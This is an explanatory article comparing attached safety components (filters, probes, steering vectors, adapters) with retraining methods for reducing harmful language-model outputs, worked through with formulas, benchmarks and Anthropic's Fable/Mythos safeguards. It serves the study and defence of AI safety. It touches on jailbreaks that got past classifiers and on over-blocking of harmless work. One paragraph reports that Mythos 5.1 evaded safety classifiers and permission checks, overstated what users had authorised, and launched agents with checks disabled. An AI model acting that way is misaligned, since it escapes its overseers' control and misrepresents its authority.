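# Modular and monolithic ways to reduce harmful outputs from language models

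## Harmful outputs and the places where they can be reduced

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies build chatbots, search tools and writing assistants on such models, which sometimes produce insults, stereotypes or instructions for a crime. In *monolithic mitigation*, the developer trains the model further so that its weights (the numbers learned in training, often billions of them) make such text less likely. In *modular mitigation*, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and attaches a component with its own parameters, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The developer can later change or remove this component. In both cases, the *base model* is the model whose outputs the developer wants to make less harmful.

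### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and the layer adds its output to what it received. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. From the last layer's activations the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

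$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Developers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from .44 to .59 and makes the output more predictable.

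If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth, so a single trial is weak evidence of how a model responds to that prompt. Each token also becomes input for the next, so a small early difference, such as opening with "I can't" instead of "Start by", can change the rest of the answer.

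### Three kinds of harm

Toxic language has been measured for longer than any other harm, mostly with Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found this definition weak. In one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, so toxicity does not reliably drive readers away. They also object to the habit of using toxicity scores to measure hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic and need not be obviously rude.

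*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) distinguishes toxicity, which is a property of the text itself whichever group it mentions, from bias, which is a difference in meaning, sentiment or performance between social groups. Bias may therefore show up only when a model's treatment of different groups is compared. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence made dialogue systems respond more offensively.

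*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides social bias into representational harms, such as stereotypes and derogatory language, and allocational harms, where groups receive unequal resources or opportunities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats quality of service as a further dimension. Social bias overlaps with toxicity, since the 2023 survey counts offensive language against a group as a representational harm. A toxicity filter can therefore remove some bias, but it can also add some. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because it named an identity.

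Help with dangerous acts covers instructions or encouragement for crimes, weapons, violence or self-harm. The content is dangerous, though the tone may be polite. Jurafsky and Martin give two answers to the question "How can I embezzle money?", one that refuses and one that begins by recommending fake expense reports. The second answer contains little that a toxicity filter would catch.

### One prompt and five points of intervention

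The embezzlement question passes several places where a developer can act on it.

The earliest place to reduce harmful outputs is before the input reaches the base model. A filter can block the question, or the developer can put a hidden instruction, called a *system prompt*, in front of it. Jurafsky and Martin report that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes a line that rules out giving information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A prompt changes the model's context and activations but not its weights. *Sysformer* (2025) replaces the fixed instruction with a trained attachment that adapts the system prompt while the base model stays frozen.

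Inside the network, a developer can alter the activations. The usual method needs two sets of examples, say refusals of harmful requests ($\mathcal{D}^+$) and helpful answers to harmless ones ($\mathcal{D}^-$). Averaging the activations in each set and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $d$, the *steering vector*. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) writes the intervention as

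$$h' = h + \lambda d$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Added while the model processes the embezzlement question, this vector should make a refusal more likely. Too large a $\lambda$ risks the same result for a question about ordinary bookkeeping.

At the logits, the developer changes the scores of possible next tokens. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" in the earlier example cuts its probability from .44 to .10, and the other three words rise in proportion to .53, .24 and .13. Choosing which tokens to penalise is the hard part. Contrastive decoding does it with a second set of logits $z^{\text{ref}}$, for instance from the same model under a prompt that invites bad behaviour, and computes

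$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t - \lambda z_t^{\text{ref}}$$

so that tokens favoured by the badly behaved version lose score. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, point out that such methods often interfere with answers that would have been safe anyway. Their own method filters out tokens by an estimate of safety, with one threshold that limits the probability of a needless intervention.

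After the model has finished a draft, a classifier can check the whole answer and replace it with a refusal if it finds instructions for embezzlement. A system can also rewrite the draft. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, use a router that assigns the draft to one of six types of harm, or to none, and then activates a small module trained to correct that type. Checks at this stage can use the complete answer, but they require extra computation.

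The remaining place is the weights. Safety training can use pairs like the two embezzlement answers and adjust $\theta$ until the refusal becomes more probable. A developer can also edit weights directly. ProFS, a method described by Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, compares internal representations of toxic and non-toxic text and extracts a few directions $V$ in which they differ most. It then replaces selected weight matrices $W$ by

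$$W^{\text{edit}} = (I - VV^\top)\,W$$

which stops those matrices from writing anything along the toxic directions. This particular edit concerns toxicity and would probably do little about embezzlement.

A customer who can use a model only through a company's interface can change prompts and check answers, but cannot edit the model's activations or weights. Side effects also differ depending on where the intervention is made. Si and colleagues tested eight methods that need no training on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the input tended to reduce unsafe answers, but could make answers less truthful and more biased, and led to more refusals of harmless questions. Editing activations did more to improve truthfulness and reduce bias, but often made the model somewhat less useful in general. Changes during decoding brought modest gains and did little damage. The comparison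 left out permanent weight edits such as ProFS, and its models (from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families) were no longer recent when it appeared.

### Separate parameters or changed weights

The distinction between modular and monolithic mitigation has a simple formal version. Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the added component. Modular mitigation replaces $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ with

$$p_{\theta,\phi}(y \mid x), \qquad \theta \text{ unchanged}$$

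and removing $\phi$ restores the base model exactly. Monolithic mitigation replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta_{\text{safe}} = \theta + \Delta$ and produces answers from $p_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(y \mid x)$. The change $\Delta$ is spread through the model's own weights. A developer who wants the old behaviour back needs a saved copy of $\theta$.

In *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey that covers far more than safety, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues describe three ways to combine a module $\phi$ with the shared weights $\theta$. The module can add something to the input, as an adaptive system prompt does. It can add a function to the chain of computations, roughly where an output filter sits. Or it can combine with the weights themselves, which they write as $\theta \oplus \phi$. They require that a developer can update a module without affecting the remaining parameters, and they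 count even a hand-written prompt as a module.

Unchanged weights, though, guarantee unchanged behaviour only after the developer switches the component off. While it is running, the component can still spoil a good answer.

A *targeted intervention* aims at one harm. The table shows that this is independent of whether the intervention can be removed, although people easily confuse the two properties.

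| | Aimed at one harm | Aimed at many harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Removable** | Toxicity filter | General guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) |
| **Permanent weight change** | Edit to the neurons that promote toxic text | General safety training |

An intervention can move from one row to another. *REAL* (2025) describes its activation steering as reversible, with no change to the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering signals into edits of individual model components, and reports a better balance between the desired behaviour and general usefulness. The aim is as narrow as it was with steering, but the developer can no longer simply switch the intervention off. "Targeted" describes only the aim, since a narrow edit may still have wide effects.

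### Low-rank updates

Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, sits on the border between modular and monolithic. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap alternative to retraining every weight. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix of side 12,288, as in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. For the full GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

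LoRA is modular as long as $B$ and $A$ stay in their own file, since $\phi = (A, B)$ and deleting it leaves $W_0$. But a developer can also add $BA$ to the weights, which removes the extra computation when the model runs. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) presents this merging as the step that prepares an adapter for deployment. Anyone who still has $A$ and $B$ can subtract $BA$ and recover $W_0$, apart from small rounding errors. The mitigation is monolithic for someone who downloads only the merged $W$, because they can't tell which part of it was the correction and so can't recover $W_0$.

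Campbell and colleagues' modules avoid this ambiguity because they use *activated LoRA*, which applies the correction only to tokens after a special activation sequence and can therefore reuse the base model's computations for the earlier text. Merging such an adapter into the weights would apply the correction to every token and prevent this reuse.

### Measuring errors and fluency

A filter usually gives each item a score and flags the item if its score is above a *threshold* that the developer picks. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

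| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Harmful (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Harmless (900)** | 45 | 855 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items that the filter misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. When the threshold is raised, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same.

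When harmful prompts are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a filter that catches 80 of them and has a 5% false positive rate also flags 495 harmless prompts, so 86% of its flags are mistakes.

*AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate the two classes before anyone chooses a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If three harmful items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. The threshold can still be badly chosen when the AUC is high, so the two error rates matter as well.

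Perspective API is a good example of how hard toxicity scores can be to interpret. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted its scores to a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, unlike real traffic, and that researchers often picked thresholds study by study. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to keep an old version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49% even though the text had not changed. The service will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the older measurements. So toxicity figures from different years are best read as comparisons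 within each study.

A mitigation can also reduce harm by wrecking the text, so researchers check fluency, often with *perplexity*. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = p_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

and a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability .44 and the following "the" has .77, which gives those two tokens a perplexity of about 1.7, as if the model were choosing each time between 1.7 equally likely words. A sharp rise on ordinary text after a mitigation suggests damage to the model's general ability to predict language. The comparison is fair only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Perplexity also has no bearing on harm, since a fluent insult can score as well as a fluent compliment.

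## Deciding between an attached component and retraining

The usual case for attaching a component, instead of changing the base model's weights, rests on five premises:

1. The developer can update the component alone.
2. The base model keeps its ordinary performance.
3. Each deployment can have its own level of protection.
4. One component can serve several models.
5. The added cost is acceptable.

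There would be little reason to retrain if all five held for the same component, but in practice they conflict. For example, a component that reads the base model's activations takes very little compute to run, but it works only with the model whose activations it was trained to read. Retraining ranges from a short round of safety training to safety pretraining, in which the developer builds precautions into the model's first training run.

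### One model with two levels of safeguards

Since June 2026 the AI company Anthropic has offered each version of one of its most capable models under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, while Claude Mythos goes only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that the two share identical weights. They differ in their safeguards, which are stricter for Fable in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, confirms the same arrangement for the newest version.

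Fable 5.1 has a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged conversation. The system uses both classifiers' outputs to determine whether to block the conversation. If it does, users on most interfaces get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The design follows Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. To train the cyber version, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges, added variants that imitate *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get past safeguards), and then added attacks from its own automated testers.

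A lot depends on these classifiers. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit for Firefox 147's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, which were run without the browser's sandbox. Opus 5 did so in 131. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on the cyber tasks that Anthropic tested, because the classifiers consistently route those tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also trained the model that Fable and Mythos share to behave safely. Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as recent Claude models, though it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Comparing Fable with Mythos therefore shows the effect of a stricter component on a model that already has safety training, but not how well a component would work in place of that training.

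### Updating the component alone

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and pulled it after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. By July 1 the model was back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that this classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the weights were the same as before. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards too, and states on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the update substantially reduces false positives.

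So companies do update components this way, and they do it quickly. However, the 99% figure covers one known technique and can't be used to predict results for the next one.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, argue for external guards partly because the model would otherwise need expensive retraining for each new safety concern. But LoRA removes much of that expense, so retraining may not be much harder than adding a guard.

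The bigger saving is probably in testing. Retraining can change any answer, so the developer has to recheck everything customers rely on, including coding, arithmetic and translation. After updating a filter, the developer mainly has to recheck which requests it flags, because all other requests get the same answers as before. A steering vector that acts on every request lacks this advantage, even though it is just as easy to replace.

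### Keeping ordinary performance

When a filter doesn't flag a request, the user gets the base model's normal answer. Problems arise when it flags harmless requests. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

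An average alarm rate over all users can hide how much the rate varies between them. Someone drafting emails may never trigger the classifier, while a programmer whose work is close to security may trigger it every day. Several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The figures accompanying *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, show a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

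Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a cleaner measurement, since only the safeguards differ. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, according to Anthropic's results table, which paddo cites. Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers with that kind of work got lower performance even though the weights were unchanged.

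A more capable base model can lead to more false alarms from an attached classifier. Anthropic explains in the system card that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber skills, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. When a miss could do more damage, the developer has reason to accept more false alarms, unless the classifier also improves.

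The classifiers seem to be improving. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and the company considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they count both correct and mistaken blocks. Calculating a false positive rate would require labeling the requests as harmful or harmless.

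### Setting the strength for each deployment

Islam and Surdeanu point out that laws, cultural norms and company policies differ, so a prompt that one organisation wants to block may be acceptable to another. With separate components, both can use the same base model. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity, so a biology laboratory can get looser biology safeguards without looser cyber safeguards.

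Changing the weights gives a developer less freedom than attaching a component. While training version 5.2, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model performs about as well in those areas as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the limit also applies to vetted Mythos customers. Anthropic would need a second set of weights to exempt any of those customers.

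An attached component is easy to adjust, which becomes a weakness once other people have the model's weights. Anthropic offers its models as a service, so customers can't simply remove the classifiers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the recommended filter. That takes no special skill, whereas undoing safety training requires further training, with suitable data, computing power and some expertise. A filter alone is therefore a poor choice for a model with public weights.

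Even when the developer controls the servers, a component can fail if the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it also launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

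### Serving several models

A guard that reads only text can sit in front of any language model. Islam and Surdeanu built one in sizes from 22 to 304 million parameters. It labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain the decision. After training on AEGIS2.0, a collection of prompts with safety labels, the largest version scored 87.5 out of 100 on test prompts from the same collection, compared with 86.8 for an 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the same data. The smaller guard scored only 79.0 and 70.0 on two other collections, so a guard that works with any model may still perform worse on some kinds of prompts.

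Components that read activations, such as probes, are harder to move between models. Two models may differ in how many layers they have and how many activations each layer computes. Further training of the same model can also change what a particular activation represents. A developer who replaces the base model therefore has to retest the probe, and probably retrain it.

In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured what a component gains from this dependence. Their adapters, developed at Apple, run beside a frozen base model and read its activations without altering them. They compared three adapter designs with guards that read only text. The table gives the AUC of each guard with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

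| Guard | Hate speech (ToxiGen) | Unsafe prompts (AEGIS2.0) | Unsafe answers (BeaverTails) | Factual errors in summaries (SummEdits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate guard, 25 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Base model, asked to judge the text | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Chain of small layers reading activations | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
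| Side network reading activations | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate guard, 7 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The side network is a shrunken copy of the base model, with layers one sixteenth as wide. It receives the base model's activations at every layer. Here it did at least as well as the separate 7-billion-parameter guard, but with Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B as base models, the full-size guard was ahead by 0.01 to 0.04 on all four datasets.

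Krishna and colleagues report improvements of up to 53% over a separate guard of similar size. That figure is for detecting factual errors, where the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.90 with Mistral. For unsafe prompts and answers, the gain was much smaller, about 0.03 with Qwen2.5-7B. The hate speech scores may also be too high for every guard, because the team removed statements with middling toxicity ratings, which are probably the hardest to classify. On these figures, a developer who runs several models and worries mainly about dangerous requests loses fairly little by choosing a small guard that reads text.

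### Paying for the component

The adapters add little computation. For a text of 500 tokens, the side network adds 0.77% to the arithmetic operations of Qwen2.5-7B, and the chain of small layers adds 0.18%. The probe adds a negligible amount. A separate guard as large as the base model adds 100% because it processes the whole text again.

Waiting time may not rise in proportion to the number of arithmetic operations. When Krishna and colleagues ran 32 texts of 1,000 tokens in one batch, the side network increased the running time from 1.960 to 2.065 seconds, or about 5%. They had not optimised the program for speed, so better engineering might reduce the increase.

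A developer can also avoid running a large guard on everything, as Anthropic does with its two stages. If the probe costs $c_p$, the large guard costs $c_g$, and the probe passes on a share $q$ of the traffic, the average extra cost is

$$c = c_p + q\,c_g$$

If a probe adds 0.1% to computing time, a large guard adds 100%, and the probe passes a share $q$ = 5% of the traffic to the guard, the two together add 5.1%. The probe's false alarms raise $q$, so they add computing time even when the guard corrects them.

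Retraining still adds no overhead to each request, once the developer has merged any LoRA correction into the weights. A component also takes work to build, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge about their more complex adapters. Preparing a side network took them one and a half to two days on eight A100 graphics processors, because it first had to learn to imitate the base model. A new base model would probably require this step again. For most services an extra 1% to 5% is easy to accept, but the overhead matters more on a phone, and the preparation time matters more for a developer whose base model changes every few months.

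### Apple's comparison with ordinary safety training

The Apple team also tested whether an attached adapter can replace safety training. As their base model they chose Zephyr-7B, which follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training. The adapter reads Zephyr's activations and produces its own logits. The system then mixes these with the base model's logits:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\left[\lambda z_b + (1-\lambda)\,z_a\right]$$

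Here $z_b$ are the base model's logits, $z_a$ are the adapter's, and $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where only the adapter's logits count, to 1, where only the base model's do.

Suppose an answer to the embezzlement question can begin only with "Start" or with the "I" of "I can't". The base model gives them logits of 2 and 0, and the adapter gives them −1 and 3. The probability of "I" is then 12% at $\lambda = 1$, 73% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 98% at $\lambda = 0$.

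The team tried several adapters. One, DSA:LST+, is a side network like the one in the guard, but better connected to the base model's activations. The team trained it with $\lambda$ = 0.5, so it learned to correct Zephyr's logits instead of writing answers on its own. Another, DSA:LLD, copies Zephyr's last two layers, and only the copies are trained. For comparison, the team gave Zephyr ordinary safety training with LoRA. They trained every version on the same pairs of answers, in which people had marked the one they preferred.

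With a fixed $\lambda$, the adapter influences the answer to every prompt, including harmless ones. The team therefore added a gate, a second side network that classifies each prompt $x$ and sets $\lambda$ accordingly:

$$\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the gate labels } x \text{ as safe} \\ 0 & \text{if the gate labels } x \text{ as unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The value for unsafe prompts can be higher than 0, but the reported results use 0. The suffix ":TA" (targeted alignment) marks the gated versions.

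| Version | MT-Bench (higher is better) | MMLU (higher is better) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| DSA:LLD:TA | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |
| DSA:LST+:TA | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |

MT-Bench rates answers in conversation, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The other two benchmarks consist of harmful requests. StrongREJECT measures how much real help the answers give, and JailbreakBench measures how many answers are safe.

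DSA:LST+:TA matched LoRA training on StrongREJECT and lost much less ordinary performance. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.18, compared with 0.70 for LoRA, and its MMLU score fell by 2.51, compared with 5.21. The two attached networks together added less than 2% to the computation. DSA:LLD:TA did not lower the MT-Bench score, but it gave more help with harmful requests and added up to 8% to the computation.

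### Weaknesses of the comparison

The LoRA model had no gate, and the gate seems to account for most of the difference. Without a gate, the best setting of DSA:LST+ reduced the StrongREJECT score by only 45% while keeping 91% of the MT-Bench score. LoRA training reduced the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. DSA:LLD without a gate was close to LoRA, at 86% and 92%.

A developer could also gate LoRA by storing its weight changes separately and applying them only to prompts that the gate flags. Harmless prompts that the gate doesn't flag would then get Zephyr's original answers, as with Apple's adapters. The system would have to process flagged prompts again, because LoRA changes the activations, but most prompts would not need this. Krishna and colleagues report no results for this combination. Their experiment is good evidence for intervening only when a prompt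 looks dangerous, but much weaker evidence for choosing adapters over LoRA.

The team trained the gate on AEGIS2.0, which has about 30,000 training examples with safety labels, but trained the LoRA model only on the preference pairs. Some of the design's apparent benefit may therefore come from the extra data.

The MMLU result lets us estimate the gate's false alarms. The team always picked the most probable next token, so a question that the gate labels as safe gets Zephyr's usual answer. The whole 2.51-point drop must therefore come from questions that the gate labelled as unsafe. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the gate flagged at least 350 of them. The true number is probably higher, since Zephyr would have answered about half of the flagged questions wrongly anyway. Exam questions are hardly harmful requests, so the gate has the same false-alarm problem as Fable's classifiers, on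 a smaller scale.

Missed prompts may matter more. When the gate labels a harmful prompt as safe, $\lambda$ is 1 and the user gets an answer from a model without safety training. The LoRA model has no gate that could fail this way. Both harm benchmarks are fixed lists of requests that other researchers published before the team built this gate, so they don't measure how well the gate handles prompts written to fool it.

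The score of 0.04 also needs some caution. Krishna and colleagues note that StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so a model that writes poor text can look safe. Without a gate, the MT-Bench score of DSA:LST+ dropped quickly when the team lowered $\lambda$ below 0.4, and the gated version uses that same network at $\lambda = 0$ to answer every flagged prompt. Some of its safe answers may just be badly written, and none of the four benchmarks would separate these from clear refusals. On JailbreakBench, the lead of 74 over 66 is a difference of eight requests out of 100 and could be chance.

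Finally, the team chose Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, because the effect of each method is easier to see in a model without safety training. Most developers now start from models that already refuse many harmful requests, so there is less harm left to remove. The team also acknowledges that the alignment tax is a particular problem for small models, and a larger model might lose less from ordinary safety training. Developers would need to repeat the test on a current model before expecting the same benefit.

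### Circumstances that favour each choice

| Circumstance | Favoured choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks or company rules change every few weeks | Component | The developer can replace it without retesting every ability of the model |
| Some customers have a legitimate need for answers that others should not get | Component | One set of weights can serve both groups |
| The developer can use the base model only through another company's interface | Component that reads text | The developer has no access to weights or activations |
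| The developer runs several base models or replaces them often | Component that reads text | Adapters and probes depend on one version of one model |
| The base model stays the same for a long time and computing power is scarce | Component that reads activations | It reuses work that the base model has already done |
| The developer publishes the weights | Retraining | Anyone can leave a separate component off |
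| The device has no room for extra computation | Retraining | Merged weights add nothing to each request |
| Many harmless requests resemble harmful ones | Neither by default | A filter causes false alarms, and safety training can cause needless refusals, so the developer has to measure both |
| A single miss could cause severe damage | Both | Safety training still offers some protection when the component misses a request |

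## Reducing harm by retraining the model

A developer who builds a model from scratch can influence its weights at three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in text that the developer chooses, which is mostly from the web and runs to hundreds of billions of tokens or more. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which contain refusals. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The last two stages are part of *post-training*, and a developer who starts from someone else's finished model can use only these two.

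### Filtering and rewriting the pretraining data

The simplest precaution is to drop harmful documents before training starts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They rated each document with both a small classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and kept the higher score. This catches more harmful text than using either one alone, but also flags more harmless text.

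Dropping a document also removes the facts in it, so the team had another language model rewrite documents scored 1 to 3. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call "moral education".

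They also inserted a warning token at random places in unsafe text. The model learns to predict this token when a text is becoming harmful. While the model writes, a search program can check how probable the warning token is after each candidate continuation and discard the half of the candidates where it is most probable. The developer can switch this search off, so the full method is partly modular.

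### Supervised safety examples

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 12%, that token adds 2.12 to the loss. At 73% it adds only 0.31.

Maini and colleagues trained models on a mixture of ordinary conversations from UltraChat-200k and safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Refusals made up about 10% of the mixture. The ordinary conversations were needed because a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse everything. After this training, even a model pretrained on unfiltered web text had an *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) close to zero on four standard benchmarks.

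### Preference training with DPO

Supervised examples show the model what to write, but not which answers to avoid. Preference training uses both. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no reward model. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

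$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer picks.

In the embezzlement example, $y_+$ is a refusal and $y_-$ is the advice about fake expense reports. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the refusal is three times as probable as before and the harmful answer half as probable. The bracket is then $\log 3 - \log 0.5 = 1.79$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid gives 0.545 and the loss is 0.608, so pushing the two answers further apart can still reduce the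 loss a lot. With $\beta = 1$, the same change brings the loss down to 0.154. Further training can then reduce the loss much less, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. It would also be 0.608 if the refusal became half as probable and the harmful answer one twelfth as probable. At least one other answer would then have become more probable, and the loss doesn't measure whether that answer is safe. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model's output is safer, so a developer has to sample its answers after DPO.

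### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the effect of DPO in the weights of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They concentrated on the feed-forward step, whose output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The weights $k_i$ determine how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the activations $x$, and $v_i$ is the vector it then adds to them. The function $f$ is fixed and nonlinear. The team trained a probe to recognise toxic text and searched for neurons whose $v_i$ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely.

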